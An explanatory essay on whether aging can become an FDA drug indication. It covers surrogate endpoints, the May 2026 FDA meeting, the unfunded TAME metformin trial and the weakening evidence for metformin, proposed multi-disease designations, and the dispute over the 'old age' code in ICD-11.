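# Aging as an FDA indication, and whether regulation limits AI-driven gains in lifespan

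## Why the FDA has approved no drug for aging

Aging raises the risk of nearly every chronic disease, including cancer, heart disease and dementia. Researchers can already postpone some of its effects in mice. Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection, lengthens the animals' lives by about 10% or more, even when treatment starts late in life. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell and for what purpose, has never approved a product for aging itself.

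Some people who expect AI to speed up biology argue that regulation, more than discovery, will determine how soon people live longer. The legal scholars Tournas and Marchant made a version of this argument before the current wave of AI. In *The Fountain of Youth Revisited* (2019), they called law and regulation "the principal barrier" to longer and healthier lives, now that scientists had found real candidates for slowing aging.

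The argument contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that aging is not an indication, meaning a condition or use for which the FDA approves a drug. No drug label has ever listed it as one. The second is that aging has no accepted endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures to decide whether a drug works. The third is that trials of all drugs take too long. These problems need different remedies. A new legal category for aging would do little without an accepted endpoint, and even with both, companies would still face years of trials.

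### How a drug gets approved

After testing a compound in cells and animals, a company asks the FDA for permission to give it to people. Researchers use Phase 1 trials, usually in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, to look for a safe dose and the common side effects. Phase 2 trials test for early signs of benefit in several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, with several hundred to about 3,000 participants, provide the main evidence on benefit and safety. Tournas and Marchant cite an estimate that the whole process takes eight to twelve years and costs $2.6 billion, about half of which is the returns that investors forgo while they wait.

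The choice of endpoint accounts for much of that time. A heart drug trial can count heart attacks and deaths, which takes years. Or it can use a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure that the FDA accepts in place of the outcome patients care about because changes in the marker predict changes in that outcome. For serious conditions, accelerated approval lets a company use a marker that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, but the company must confirm the benefit later. Aging drugs have no marker that qualifies for either route.

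### Whether the law requires a disease

A drug need not treat a disease to win FDA approval. US law defines a drug partly as a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and partly as one "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Either purpose is enough. The company must then supply substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, though fertility is not an illness. Still, a common view is that the FDA must recognize aging as a disease before it can approve a drug for it. Tournas and Marchant, who quote the statute, lean this way, reasoning that a substance shown to treat or prevent aging would probably not win approval for that use otherwise. But they also mention balding and menopause as natural conditions for which the FDA has approved drugs, and they suggest that a company could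 use the structure-or-function wording to seek approval for frailty or wrinkles.

So the law does not require aging to be classified as a disease before the FDA can approve a drug for it. A company could, for example, seek a label for delaying the loss of mobility in people over 70. It would have to define who should take the drug and how they would benefit. Classification as a disease still matters somewhat in practice, because insurers may be more willing to pay for treating a disease, and accelerated approval is available only for serious conditions.

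### The FDA's position in May 2026

Steven Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, said at a public meeting in Washington on 27 May 2026 that the agency had approved nothing for an aging indication and had accepted no endpoint for such a claim. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026) records the meeting, which gave the fullest recent account of the agency's thinking. Congress created the foundation, a nonprofit, to support the FDA.

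The FDA has also not validated any biomarker of aging, which is a measurement of how much a body has aged, independent of its age in years. The best known are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. Some of them correlate with later illness and death, but Kozlowski said that correlation is not enough. Researchers must show that changing the marker with a treatment predicts a better outcome for the patient, and no one has shown this for any aging clock.

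Jeffrey Siegel, whose FDA office evaluates new biomarkers and outcome measures, expected a long wait for a validated surrogate. He explained that validating one usually takes randomized trials of a treatment that works, and he doubted that the field had such a treatment yet (Reagan-Udall Foundation, 2026, afternoon transcript). The problem is nearly circular, because validating a surrogate requires convincing trials, which are slow and expensive to run in healthy people without a surrogate.

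In the meantime, FDA staff want evidence about how people feel, function or survive. Lisa Yanoff, deputy director of the office that reviews heart, kidney and hormone drugs, said the FDA could approve a drug for improving walking distance, oxygen uptake during exercise and performance on a cognitive test, but "we're not going to go ahead and call that aging in a vacuum". As a precedent for broader claims, she cited cachexia, the severe wasting that accompanies cancer and some other illnesses. Cachexia also lacks a clear definition, and a company that wants it on the label must show effects on several of its aspects, such as appetite, body weight and function.

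Yanoff and a colleague, Justin Penzenstadler, asked companies to come forward now with specific proposals. Penzenstadler thought that the regulatory framework already existed and that survival and disability-free survival were ready to use as endpoints. His example was the proposed TAME trial of the diabetes drug metformin, whose design the FDA had discussed with the investigators in 2015. That morning Kozlowski had called mortality meaningful but impractical, so the agency's staff do not entirely agree. These were also personal remarks, and no regulatory commitments were made at the meeting.

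Three years earlier, at a webinar on 3 May 2023, then FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that outside parties would have to develop endpoints covering several diseases before the agency could start to build a framework. Industry and researchers first had to reach consensus on the science, according to *'Anti-Aging' R&D?* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Yanoff no longer asked companies to wait for consensus, at least if they would settle for a claim about measured functions. Less has changed for a claim about aging itself, for which the field still has to supply the definition.

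Many researchers seem to have lost interest in whether aging is classified as a disease. Jamie Justice, who directs the prize competition XPRIZE Healthspan, gave early results from a survey of senior investigators connected with it. About 90% rejected classifying aging as a disease, while 87% named the lack of a surrogate endpoint as the most significant regulatory barrier. People competing for a healthspan prize are not a neutral sample, but they would probably want the disease label if they thought it would help.

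### What a trial of an aging drug should measure

The sharpest disagreement at the meeting was over endpoints. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine argued for counting deaths, because a death is unambiguous and a composite score is easy to dispute. Given the raw data and a big enough computer, he said, he could find another credible-looking composite that gave a different answer. Since no trial can follow people from youth to death, he proposed randomizing people of many ages and comparing death rates over about five years. If the drug lowered the rate by a similar amount at every age, and also extended the full lifespan of rodents, he would accept for practical purposes that it extends lifespan. When his group tested this shortcut on rat and mouse data, stopping the studies at two years almost always gave the same answer as waiting for the full lifespan, though it required about five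 times as many animals.

A trial with mortality as its primary endpoint would have to be very large. By the standard formula for survival trials, it needs roughly 2,800 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in the death rate. Around 1% of Americans aged about 60 die each year, so a trial in that group would have to follow some 60,000 people for five years. A trial in younger people would need many more. Only 32% of Justice's respondents supported mortality as a primary endpoint. Others object that patients care more about healthspan, the years they live in good health, than about lifespan. Allison replied that if only the healthy share of a life mattered, a healthy person would lose nothing by dying today.

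John Beard of Columbia University thinks that death, disability and even frailty arrive too late to be useful measures. He proposed measuring intrinsic capacity, which combines a person's movement, cognition, senses, psychological state and vitality. The idea dates from a 2015 World Health Organization report, and the organization's disease classification now has a code for a decline in intrinsic capacity. In several large population studies, low intrinsic capacity predicted death and dependence on care even after researchers adjusted for age, sex, social position and existing diseases. Because the measure is continuous, doctors could track it in adults much as pediatricians track children's growth, and a trial might detect a benefit before anyone fell ill.

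Intrinsic capacity predicts death, but that does not make it a valid surrogate for death, because a drug that speeds up a slow walk may not prevent any deaths. Supporters answer that walking and remembering matter to people directly, so a trial need not prove any further benefit. Penzenstadler agreed that such measures need much less validation. This argument is stronger for individual capacities than for the overall score. A panel convened by ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, recommended separate scores for each domain and did not consider the overall score ready to serve as a universal primary endpoint. It also held that a gain in one domain is not enough to show a broader effect on aging. Researchers still dispute what "vitality" means. Simple tests can also be noisy. David Glass of the drug company Regeneron complained that the six-minute walk depends on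 motivation, and that many muscle drugs had been abandoned because of tests like it.

Stephen Kritchevsky of Wake Forest University favored an index of accumulated deficits, which is the proportion of a list of age-related health problems that a person has. Someone with 10 problems out of 40 scores 0.25. Nobody can predict which diseases a person will develop, but the index rises with any of them. Kritchevsky's main evidence was Look AHEAD, a trial of diet, exercise and weight loss in more than 5,000 people with type 2 diabetes. The program lowered the index early, and the benefit lasted almost 20 years, consistent with slowing aging by about one year. The same trial had failed on its main endpoint, cardiovascular events. Supporters can argue that the index detected a real benefit that a single-disease endpoint missed, while sceptics can argue that it made a failed trial look like a success.

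Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had a related worry about TAME's composite endpoint, which combined several diseases. The most common component might determine the whole result, and even a positive result would not prove that the drug had acted through aging. Kritchevsky's next planned trial, of caloric restriction, also lends some support to Allison's complaint. Its index has about 14 components, which the team chose partly because weight loss was likely to improve them. That choice is sensible for such a trial, but it makes the score hard to compare with one built for another treatment.

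Two programs are now paying for evidence that might settle some of this. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's July summary of the meeting lists up to $144 million for PROSPR, an ARPA-H program with seven teams, and $101 million for XPRIZE Healthspan. PROSPR is developing clinic and home tests of intrinsic capacity and using them to evaluate drugs. XPRIZE will reward treatments that, in one-year trials, restore muscle, cognitive and immune function in people aged 50 or over by the equivalent of at least 10 years of aging. A year is long enough to see whether people grow stronger or think faster, but seeing whether they then avoid disease will take longer follow-up. ARPA-H and XPRIZE also funded the May meeting, which may partly explain how much of the day was spent on function.

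### The disease-first route

Meanwhile, companies usually test a drug that acts on the biology of aging, called a gerotherapeutic, against one recognized disease. Andrew Brack, who runs PROSPR, suggested frailty as an early target because it is serious, lacks good treatment and might qualify for accelerated approval. He put the five-year survival of frail people at about 40%, similar to that of people with ovarian cancer.

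The route can work. SGLT2 inhibitors began as diabetes drugs, and later trials, which included people without diabetes, showed that they also protect the heart and kidneys. Nir Barzilai of Albert Einstein College of Medicine sees these broad benefits as a sign that the drugs act on aging itself. The trials do not establish that, but regulators did not have to decide whether it was true for patients to receive the drugs. The full range of uses came slowly because each group of specialists ran its own trials in turn.

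Eric Morgen, chief operating officer of the biotechnology company BioAge Labs, attributes the delay to incentives. BioAge's lead drug, BGE-102, blocks a protein that promotes inflammation. In Phase 1 it lowered C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, by 80% to 86%, and the company is taking it into trials for cardiovascular disease and an eye complication of diabetes. Morgen argues that most of the value of such a drug would lie in preventing many diseases at once, but that investors barely count this value because prevention trials are long, costly and distant. He supports the THRIVE Act, a proposal from the Kitalys Institute for a new healthspan indication. Under the proposal, a drug could go on sale early if it had good safety data and strong evidence, perhaps from animals, that it works against two or more age-related diseases. Its maker would then have five years to produce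 much better evidence and another five to prove prevention, or the drug would come off the market.

Morgen's company would benefit from such a law, and under the plan, healthy people would take a drug before anyone had shown that it prevents disease in them. Still, he identifies a problem overlooked in the dispute over definitions. The FDA is not stopping BioAge from testing its drug, but the company has little financial reason to run the trial that would matter most for lifespan.

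Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded, has taken this route even with a therapy meant to make cells younger. Its gene therapy ER-100 uses a harmless virus to carry three genes into cells of the eye, where they are supposed to restore a younger pattern of gene activity without erasing the cell's identity, an approach called partial reprogramming. The antibiotic doxycycline switches the genes on. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a Phase 1 trial in two diseases of the optic nerve, glaucoma and a condition in which the nerve loses its blood supply. The law firm ArentFox Schiff stressed in *The Eyes Have It* that the agency had allowed a trial with a defined disease, treatment in one eye and standard tests of vision, and had not reclassified aging or endorsed aging biomarkers.

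The first patient received the therapy in June, as Ledford reported in *World-first* (2026). The trial can enroll up to 18 people. In October the company released results for the first three glaucoma patients, all on the lowest dose. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) reports that at day 56, two showed signs of improvement in their visual field and none had a serious adverse event. Three people are too few to tell an effect from chance, and nobody yet knows whether the gains will last once the patients stop taking doxycycline. 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026) reports a warning from the biologist Matt Kaeberlein that a catastrophic side effect is quite possible at this early stage. The company says it is targeting one age-related disease at a time and leaving whole-body aging for the distant future, so success would earn a label for glaucoma rather than aging.

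A set of older trials shows how the choice of endpoint can determine whether a drug succeeds. Joan Mannick, now at Altos Labs, described them at the May meeting. From 2010, Mannick's team at Novartis, and later at the company resTORbio, gave older adults low doses of drugs that inhibit mTOR, the protein that rapamycin blocks. After six weeks of treatment, people responded better to influenza vaccine and reported fewer respiratory infections. A second trial, which recorded infections as they occurred, found the same. The team then ran a Phase 2b trial through 16 weeks of winter, which counted people as infected only if they had symptoms and a laboratory test identified a pathogen. Mannick and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 19% of people on the most successful dose had such an infection, compared with 28% on placebo.

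For Phase 3, the FDA asked the company to use a different endpoint that counted everyone with symptoms of a respiratory infection, whatever the cause. The agency reasoned that patients care about their symptoms and that hardly anyone gets a nasal swab for a cold outside trials. Among roughly 1,000 participants, 26% of the treated group and 25% of the placebo group met that definition, and the trial failed.

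Mannick blames the endpoint, since older people often cough or have a runny nose without any infection. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If half the recorded illnesses had other causes, a drug that cut infections by 30% would cut the total by only 15%, and a trial of that size would usually miss it. But the Phase 3 result shows no hint of benefit, and Mannick's own account is consistent with a weaker drug than the early trials suggested. She now suspects that it reduces the severity of infections more than their number, and that it helps mainly people over 75. Even in the failed trial, treated participants showed stronger antiviral gene activity, so the drug had some biological effect, but the Phase 3 design could not show whether that effect was enough to keep people well.

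One later trial gives Mannick's view some support. In nursing homes under lockdown early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 23% of residents on placebo developed severe COVID-19 and half of those died, while nobody on the mTOR inhibitor had any symptoms. The trial was very small, and Mannick never published it.

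## The TAME trial of metformin

The TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would count several kinds of illness at once, whereas Mannick's team had to choose one. It is the best-known attempt to win approval for something close to aging itself. Nir Barzilai, who leads the effort, has been seeking funding for it since 2015.

### Why metformin

Metformin lowers blood sugar, partly by making the liver produce less glucose. Doctors have prescribed it for type 2 diabetes since 1957, and it is still the usual first treatment. It costs about six cents a dose, according to a 2022 article in the health news outlet STAT. The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), the nonprofit that manages the trial, says on its project website, *The TAME Trial*, that a research network funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended metformin because it was safe and cheap. Safety and a low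 price matter in a drug that healthy people might take for decades.

*Metformin as a Tool to Target Aging* (Barzilai, Crandall and colleagues, 2016) set out the scientific case. In cells, metformin inhibits mTOR, as rapamycin does, and reduces inflammation and insulin signaling. It had lengthened life in several strains of mice, by 4% to about 40%. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a randomized trial in more than 3,000 Americans at high risk of diabetes, metformin cut new cases by 31% over about three years. In a British trial, diabetic patients on metformin had 36% fewer deaths from all causes than patients on conventional treatment.

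The rest of the human evidence was observational. One analysis of many studies found 31% fewer cancers among people taking metformin, and a study in Singapore found a 51% lower risk of cognitive impairment. Barzilai and colleagues argued that lower blood sugar alone would not explain benefits across such different diseases. They acknowledged that most of the heart studies compared metformin with other diabetes drugs, some of which might harm the heart.

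### The design

The investigators plan to give 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 79, either metformin or a placebo for about six years. Neither the participants nor their doctors would know who was taking metformin. Wake Forest University would coordinate the trial across 14 US centers. *Repurposing effect of cardiovascular-metabolic drug to increase lifespan* gives the dose as 1,500 mg of slow-release metformin.

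Barzilai, in *PHASE III trials*, an undated set of slides, described two groups of participants. People in one group would have no cardiovascular disease, cancer or cognitive impairment, but they would walk slowly, or be obese and have high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. People in the other would already have one or two of those three conditions. Both groups are likelier than average to fall ill within six years, so the trial would record more events. The slides list these outcomes:

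| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Primary | Time to a new diagnosis of cardiovascular disease (heart attack, stroke, heart failure, peripheral artery disease or a procedure to restore blood flow), cancer, mild cognitive impairment or dementia; or death |
| Secondary | Time to death, lasting severe difficulty walking a quarter of a mile or climbing 10 steps, a new limitation in basic daily activities, or cognitive impairment; also the primary composite with type 2 diabetes added |
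| Tertiary | Build-up of 14 chronic conditions, such as osteoporosis and depression; falls, pneumonia and other acute events; walking speed and other functions; pain, sleep and fatigue |

The cancer component of the primary endpoint omits prostate cancer and non-melanoma skin cancer, as *Recommendations for biomarker data collection in clinical trials by longevity biotechnology companies* (2025) notes. The endpoint also omits diabetes, the one disease that metformin clearly prevents. Including diabetes would have made success more likely, but critics could then have attributed the result to metformin's effect on blood sugar.

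By the standard formula for such trials, about 630 events give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in the event rate. TAME would reach that number if roughly one in five participants had an event, which is plausible at their ages. It would probably not detect a 10% reduction.

The composite endpoint stands in for aging because age raises the risk of all the diseases in it, while a person's genes and circumstances influence which comes first. A drug that delayed heart attacks might just be acting on the arteries, but if it also delayed cancer and dementia, it would more probably be acting on something the three have in common. Many participants would already be taking pills for blood pressure or cholesterol, so any further delay would be harder to attribute to those risk factors.

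The planners considered and rejected other endpoints, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, an essay from the SENS Research Foundation, which favors therapies that repair damage in tissues. A trial that counted only deaths would have taken too long in healthy people. In people who were already ill, one disease, probably heart disease, would have dominated the result. The planners also rejected falls, incontinence and other common problems of old age.

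A composite endpoint also produces more events, so a trial needs fewer people. But that advantage depends on the drug affecting most of the components. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* warns that a drug that helps with one component and worsens another can look as if it does nothing. TAME would also count a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment the same as a death. When the physician Peter Attia questioned this in an interview on his website, Barzilai replied that each of these outcomes adds to health spending.

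### What the FDA accepted in 2015

Barzilai went to the FDA with academics from more than a dozen universities. STAT reported that the agency agreed to the trial, to many people's surprise. In Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024), Steven Austad, one of the researchers who made the case, recalled that the audience was receptive. Kozlowski was also there, and according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, he described the subject as a framework for preventing multimorbidity, meaning two or more chronic diseases in the same person.

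The FDA was willing to let a trial count several diseases together. None of these accounts mentions a promise to approve metformin if the trial succeeded, or to recognize aging as an indication. AFAR says only that it hopes for such an indication. In his slides, Barzilai gave the aim as an indication for "the delay of age-related morbidities", and *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials* (2023) suggests that TAME could lead to an indication for aging "or at least multimorbidity". So a successful trial would probably get metformin a label for delaying a list of diseases in older people. The label might not contain the word "aging", but no drug has one like it, and other companies could cite it as a precedent.

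Some FDA officials wanted the investigators to end the trial early if metformin clearly reduced any single disease, so that people at risk of that disease could start taking it. This is a serious ethical point, since continuing would leave half the participants on a placebo, but stopping would leave the question about aging unanswered. Espeland and Crimmins argued in *Clinical Trials Targeting Aging and Age-Related Multimorbidity* (2017) that the rules for monitoring such trials should be based on aging-related outcomes rather than individual diseases. Barzilai seems to have won the argument with the FDA, according to the essay *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, which also warns that later officials may not feel bound by what their predecessors accepted.

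### Why nobody has paid for it

Published estimates of TAME's cost run from $30 million to $75 million, and the 2024 estimate was $45 million to $70 million. By comparison, Phase 3 testing for a single ordinary indication can cost more than $500 million, according to *The Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives.

Metformin is generic, so any manufacturer can sell it, and doctors can already prescribe it for whatever purpose they think fit. A company that paid for TAME could not keep the resulting sales for itself, so AFAR became the sponsor and looked for donors.

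STAT reported in 2022 that the NIH had offered about $9 million for work on biomarkers. In 2024, Michigan Public reported that the National Institute on Aging, part of the NIH, had set aside about $5 million. Barzilai said that before WeWork collapsed, its founder, Adam Neumann, had offered to pay for the whole trial. In 2022 Barzilai courted young cryptocurrency millionaires at a meeting in Lisbon, and told an audience that Hevolution, a Saudi-funded foundation, would cover a third of the cost. Hevolution responded that it had not decided to fund any specific project. Barzilai once described the trial as fully funded, but within weeks the Financial Times reported that he had $22 million. He told STAT that he had "no credibility anymore" after predicting for seven years that the trial would start within the year.

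TAME still has not started, so it has no results. In July 2026, the Reagan-Udall Foundation called the trial "previously proposed", and in August AFAR was asking for "visionary donors" to help launch it.

It is hard to call this a regulatory failure. The FDA raised no objection that stopped the trial, and the trial needs less money than the budget of either the PROSPR program or XPRIZE Healthspan. Funders had money for aging research and spent it on other things. Barzilai thinks billionaires want a "moonshot" and that TAME is not one.

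Regulation does add to the cost indirectly. Because there is no accepted surrogate endpoint, TAME cannot do what the first statin trials did, which was to measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. The FDA could perhaps reduce the cost by a smaller amount. At the May meeting, Penzenstadler pointed to an international guideline that lets sponsors collect less safety data on drugs with well-known risks, and thought the field used it too little.

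A larger problem is that the system rewards companies for developing new molecules but offers them very little for finding new uses for old ones. Faster approvals would not change that. A public funder could solve the problem for one drug by paying for its trial, if the drug was worth testing.

### Whether metformin slows aging

The case for metformin was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Much of the early excitement came from a 2014 study by Bannister and colleagues, which used British primary care records to compare diabetic patients who took only metformin with similar people without diabetes. *Beyond Diabetes* (2026) puts the number of people in the study at 180,000. After adjustment, the diabetic patients' median survival was 18% longer. This was surprising, since having diabetes at 50 normally shortens a person's life by about six years.

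*Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (Keys, Hallas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two features of Bannister's study that favored the drug. Bannister's team stopped following patients once they needed a second diabetes drug, so it counted them only while they were doing well. It also chose controls who never developed diabetes later in the records. People who died early could not develop it later, so this rule put too many early deaths in the control group.

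Two attempts to repeat the finding failed. In Denmark, people who started on metformin alone died at 1.5 to 2 times the rate of people without diabetes. Another study, with 20 years of follow-up, found a death rate 69% higher. Keys led the Danish study, so he has a stake in the argument, but his review acknowledges that his team could not explain one difference between the British and Danish data. Death rates matched for every group except the metformin users, who died at a far lower rate in Britain. Metformin could still slow aging a little without making up for the harm that diabetes does, so the failed replications don't prove that it has no effect on aging.

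The cancer findings have a similar weakness. If researchers count everyone who ever took metformin as a user from the day of diagnosis, they wrongly credit the drug for the time before the first prescription, which patients had to survive to be counted as users. This error is called immortal time bias. Keys and colleagues cite a review of 24 influential studies of metformin and cancer that found it in 13. Across 22 later randomized trials with 5,943 cancer patients, adding metformin to treatment did not improve survival. However, those trials tested treatment, while TAME is about prevention.

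The most relevant evidence comes from the long follow-up of the Diabetes Prevention Program, whose participants did not have diabetes when they joined. After about 20 years, the death rate in the metformin group was 99% of the rate in the placebo group. The rate of major cardiovascular events was 103% of the placebo rate, and the cancer rate was 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Metformin did not prevent frailty either. The comparison was imperfect because many people in the placebo group developed diabetes and began taking metformin. The placebo group averaged 2.3 years on the drug, against 10.7 in the metformin group, but adjusting for this did not change the findings. These results don't strengthen the case for TAME. However, only 453 people died in the whole study, which also had a third group on a lifestyle program, and that is too few to rule out a 10% or 15% reduction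 in deaths.

The double-blind, randomized MET-PREVENT trial tested metformin in older people with sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, who were also frail or close to it (Rennie, Witham and colleagues, 2022). Keys and colleagues (2025) report that after four months metformin had not improved walking speed, grip strength, muscle mass, quality of life or the ability to manage daily activities, and participants tolerated it poorly. A small four-month trial cannot show whether the drug would delay disease in fitter people over six years. The poor tolerance is still a warning for TAME, which would recruit slow walkers and depends on their continuing to take the pills. Two other small trials found that metformin reduced some of the benefits older adults got from exercise, including gains in muscle.

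The mouse evidence has weakened too. In 2016 the Interventions Testing Program, a US government project that tests candidate drugs at three laboratories, found no significant gain in lifespan from metformin among 863 mice. The program copied its dose from a 2013 study in which mice had lived about 6% longer, so the result can't be explained by a toxic dose, which Barzilai and colleagues had suggested as the cause of some earlier failures in animals.

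Some results still favor the drug. In one trial, COVID-19 patients who took metformin had 38% fewer emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths, and were less likely to develop long COVID. But this was not the trial's main endpoint, and a second trial found no benefit. Twelve old male monkeys given metformin did better on cognitive tests and several biological markers of aging. Larger trials in people with prediabetes and heart disease should finish between 2028 and 2030, probably before TAME could report results.

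At the May 2026 meeting, Barzilai still listed metformin among existing drugs that may act broadly on aging. He also defends TAME on grounds that do not depend on how well the drug works. He told STAT that the trial is "more about political achievement" and that "Metformin is a tool to get aging as an indication." *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* predicts that metformin will fail but still supports the trial, because running it would establish a precedent for better drugs.

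A failed trial would show that investigators can run such a study, but this argument overlooks that the FDA would have no label to approve, so nobody would learn what claim it was willing to allow. The essay also concedes that a failure after so much publicity could put the public and politicians off the whole field. If the aim is to set a precedent, it would make more sense to use TAME's design to test a drug that is more likely to work. SGLT2 inhibitors are one candidate, since they received all 12 points in Barzilai's own scoring system.

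### Turning TAME's logic into law

The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives wants Congress to make trials like TAME easier for companies to run. Its June 2026 proposal, *The Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation*, would cover drugs that act on a biological mechanism shared by two or more serious diseases of aging, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, kidney disease, sarcopenia and some cancers. To qualify, a company would need early evidence in patients that its drug might help with the diseases it named. A company that qualified would get close guidance from Phase 1 onward and a single FDA team drawn from the relevant review divisions. At present, a company seeking claims in heart disease, diabetes and dementia must deal with three divisions, which may want different endpoints. The group estimates that developing a drug for several indications takes three to five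 years longer than developing it for one.

A month later the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives published a narrower version, *The Multi-Disease Prevention Designation* (2026). It applies only to prevention and describes trials of five to seven years with one protocol and a composite endpoint, much like TAME. It explicitly excludes a general "healthspan" or "aging" indication. A drug's label would name the diseases it had prevented, and the FDA's standard of evidence would stay the same. The group hopes to attach the measure to the bill renewing the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, which Congress must pass by the end of September 2027.

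Avoiding the word "aging" is sensible because it lets a company ask for a useful label without first settling what aging is. The July proposal is less convincing where it blames TAME's problems on "bespoke, siloed negotiations" with the FDA. TAME got through its negotiations in 2015 and then ran out of donors, and the proposal includes no money for trials. The proposal would mainly help companies that have a patented drug and a reason to test it. It would also let them use intrinsic capacity scores as surrogate endpoints once ARPA-H had validated them, which it has not yet done.

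The Kitalys Institute's draft law, the THRIVE Act, addresses funding more directly, because early sales of a drug could help pay for its long prevention trial. That would do little for metformin, whose makers compete on price, but it could persuade a company to fund a trial of a new drug like BioAge's. However, healthy people would bear more of the risk. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, argued in May that being "well-tolerated" is not enough for a drug that healthy people may take for years.

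## The "old age" code in the WHO's classification of diseases

While Barzilai was looking for money to test metformin, other longevity advocates sought recognition for aging from the World Health Organization (WHO), which publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In June 2018 the WHO released the eleventh revision, ICD-11, with an entry for "old age". Sinclair and Barzilai wrote in WIRED that this line could be "one of the most important documents in human history", because it might lead to drugs for aging and change regulators' attitudes. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Should we treat aging as a disease rather than something that's inevitable?* (2019) repeated the passage. Geriatricians and older people's organizations protested, and the WHO renamed the entry. Both supporters and opponents assumed that the code had a good deal of power.

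### What the classification is for

The ICD assigns codes to health problems so that countries can count them the same way. Governments use the codes on death certificates to compile national statistics on causes of death, hospitals and insurers use them for billing, and researchers use them to find relevant patients in medical records. The first international version dates from 1893, and the WHO took it over after 1948. ICD-11 has more than 17,000 categories, and 132 countries had at least begun to adopt it by May 2026, according to the WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026).

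Many entries in the classification are not diseases. The WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* describes the contents as "diseases, disorders, health conditions and much more". One chapter covers symptoms and other findings that a doctor cannot tie to a particular disease, such as fatigue, shock and disturbed sleep. The WHO put "old age" in that chapter, under the code MG2A, so it did not classify old age as a disease.

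The category already existed in ICD-10, the previous revision, as "senility" (code R54). Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022), in *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*, explain that the WHO changed the name because "senility" had come to sound insulting. In a statement titled *Old age*, the WHO said that the category is used for quality control and for coding unclear statements by doctors. Queen Elizabeth II's death certificate, for example, gives "old age" as the only cause. If many deaths in a region are coded this way, statisticians can tell that doctors there are not recording causes well.

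ICD-11 added the code XT9T, meaning "ageing-related". It is an extension code, which a coder attaches to another code to add detail. For example, immune deficiency is coded 4A20, and immune deficiency due to aging is coded 4A20 with XT9T. The International Longevity Alliance, an advocacy group that had asked the WHO to classify aging as a disease, announced that the WHO had partially implemented its proposal. A 2018 journal editorial, *Opening the door to treating ageing as a disease*, described the code as the WHO's acknowledgement that aging is a major risk factor for disease. Being a risk factor is a weaker status than being a disease, though companies sell many drugs for risk factors such as high cholesterol.

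### The campaign against "old age"

Opposition grew in Brazil in mid-2021, after the Portuguese translation appeared with an announcement that the country would adopt ICD-11 in January 2022. The Brazilian branch of the International Longevity Centre led a campaign under a hashtag meaning "old age is not a disease", and the national geriatrics society soon joined. Emily Schuler described the dispute in the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *ICD-11 and an argument about "old age"*. CENIE's *Dying of old age* reports that a confederation of older people's organizations in Spain demanded the removal of the WHO's director-general.

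The Brazilian leaders, Alexandre Kalache and Carlos André Uehara, were most worried about death certificates. About 75% of deaths in Brazil are from chronic diseases in people over 60. If doctors wrote "old age" on many of those certificates, heart disease and cancer would seem less common than they are, and governments would have less reason to fund prevention. At the time, Brazilian doctors could list old age only as a contributing cause of death. Schuler inferred that Kalache and Uehara expected the new code to weaken that rule.

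Banerjee, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Not a disease*, were more concerned with patients. A doctor who blames an illness on age may stop looking for a treatable cause. People of the same age also differ so much in health that their age is of little use for diagnosis or choosing a treatment. Banerjee and colleagues argued that older people already received worse care because of prejudice about age, which the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed, and that an official code would make the prejudice look respectable. They also feared that it would help companies selling false promises of eternal youth. They wanted the WHO to stop using aging as either a diagnosis or a cause and to list frailty instead. This would have meant removing XT9T too.

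The concern about missed illness is serious, but it applied equally to "senility", a term that doctors had seldom used for 30 years. The campaigners gave no evidence that doctors would use the category more under a new name, although they might have, since "old age" is a kinder term for a family to read on a certificate. Banerjee and colleagues accepted that the WHO did not intend to call old age a disease, but said that most people were reading the code that way. Sinclair and Barzilai's article about the code gives this some support, because its headline called for people to treat aging as a disease.

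### The new wording

In October 2021 the campaigners met the WHO's ICD-11 committee, and they then submitted a formal proposal with three possible replacements:

- **Senescence**, the biological term for deterioration with age.
- **Frailty**, a state in which the body has so little in reserve that everyday stresses can do serious harm. It predicts death independently of age and can sometimes be reversed.
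- **Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity**, which refers to a loss of the physical and mental capacities that Beard wants trials to measure.

The WHO chose the third, which drew on its own earlier work on healthy aging. A doctor who uses the new term is saying that the patient has lost some capacity, whereas "old age" could describe anyone of 90.

The WHO kept the code XT9T, "ageing-related". *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*, published by the longevity news site Lifespan.io, described the code as unchanged, but Rabheru, Byles and Kalache report that the WHO changed "pathological" to "biological" in its definition, which had read "caused by pathological processes" that make the body less able to adapt. Their account is probably more reliable, because they took part in the negotiations. The edit removed the only wording in either code that came close to calling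 aging itself a disease.

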